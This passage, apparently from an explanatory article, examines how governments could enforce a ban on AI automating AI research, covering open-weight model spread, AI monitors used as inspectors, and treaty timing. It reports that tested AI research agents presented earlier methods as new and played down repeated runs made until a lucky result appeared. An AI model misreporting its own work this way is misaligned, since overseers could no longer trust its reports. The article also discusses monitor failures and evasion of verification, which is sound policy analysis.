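Running such a model takes dozens of chips today, but it may soon take fewer. Epoch AI reported in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the best AI systems within a year. If the same holds for research ability, then soon after an open-weight model could do forbidden research on a large cluster, a smaller one could do it on a home computer.

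Scher suggests several ways to prevent this. Governments could restrict the release of models that are good at AI research and require companies to protect the parameters of unreleased ones. They could also limit what developers teach new models, for example by capping computer code at 5% of the training data and setting a maximum score on tests of research skill. Finally, they could let monitored chips run only approved models. However, nobody can yet prove that a model lacks a dangerous ability, and a cap on code would also make legal models worse at programming, one of their most valuable uses. Scher also thinks a well-resourced state could probably steal parameters from a company, so keeping a model closed would be more effective against private violators than against rival governments.

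### What could AI do for the enforcers?

Inspectors could use AI to read far more than human staff could, including every new paper, an organisation's code and the billions of tokens on a seized server. The experiments with AI researchers give some idea of how reliable AI reviewers would be. In the August contest, Prime Intellect had a language model audit every attempt each hour, and stopped the audits after hundreds of reports had found no cheating. In the May experiment, an AI monitor overlooked one agent's best result because the agent had not formally submitted it, although nobody had told the monitor to ignore such results. That mistake was harmless, but a similar one in a treaty inspection could hide a violation.

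A stronger reason for caution is that the AI agents Owen and Bye tested described methods from earlier work as new, and said little about repeating runs until one gave a good result by chance. An AI enforcement system needs to distinguish new methods from old ones and describe them accurately. Human inspectors would therefore have to check a sample of its decisions, including cases where it found nothing wrong.

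Using AI reviewers also conflicts with preventing automated research. A model that understands training code well enough to spot a subtle improvement may be able to invent one, an ability governments would want to keep from spreading. Recognising a method is probably easier than discovering it, so a weaker model might be good enough. If not, the verification body would have to guard its own reviewer as closely as any forbidden model.

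AI will help enforcement most where inspectors already have access and checks are already strongest. It could make code review at a registered company much better, but it can't read files on a private server that nobody knows about. On balance, automation makes small secret teams harder to find.

### Why the starting date matters

Most AI research now needs both skilled people and chips, so governments can restrict either. Once AI can do all the research, Scher writes, "only compute is needed". He concludes that secret data centres are the hardest problem for a research ban, because they could run both the experiments and the AI systems that plan them. The ban's success would then depend on how well governments could find hidden chips.

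| When the ban begins | What a secret project needs | What governments can still restrict |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI can do the research alone | Skilled people and chips | People, models and chips |
| After a closed model can do it | Chips, and either skilled people or a stolen model | Access to the model, and chips |
| After an open-weight model can do it | Chips | Chips |

Scher and colleagues want their treaty to take effect before AI can automate AI research, and warn that delay raises the chance of developments that would defeat verification. They cited forecasts from 2025 that this automation would arrive between 2028 and 2033. OpenAI now aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. If it succeeded then and open-weight models stayed three to seven months behind, anyone could download an equivalent between June and October 2028. The interval could be longer if developers decided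 not to release such a model, but governments shouldn't count on having years to respond.

A treaty would stop new open-weight models from catching up, because its limit of 10^24 FLOP is below the compute already used to train the leading ones. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP. The best model available to a secret team would therefore be roughly the best one downloaded before the treaty began, plus any improvements the team could make through post-training. If the treaty had begun in early December 2026, that model would have been something like Kimi K3.1 Pro. Its predecessor could tune an optimiser well on its own but had not invented a new one.

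A ban adopted after AI systems can do the research would still have some effect. An automated researcher with eight chips can't run a test that needs a thousand, and inspectors could still review code on large monitored clusters. But governments would have lost the help of frightened colleagues, reluctant experts and people who obey the law.
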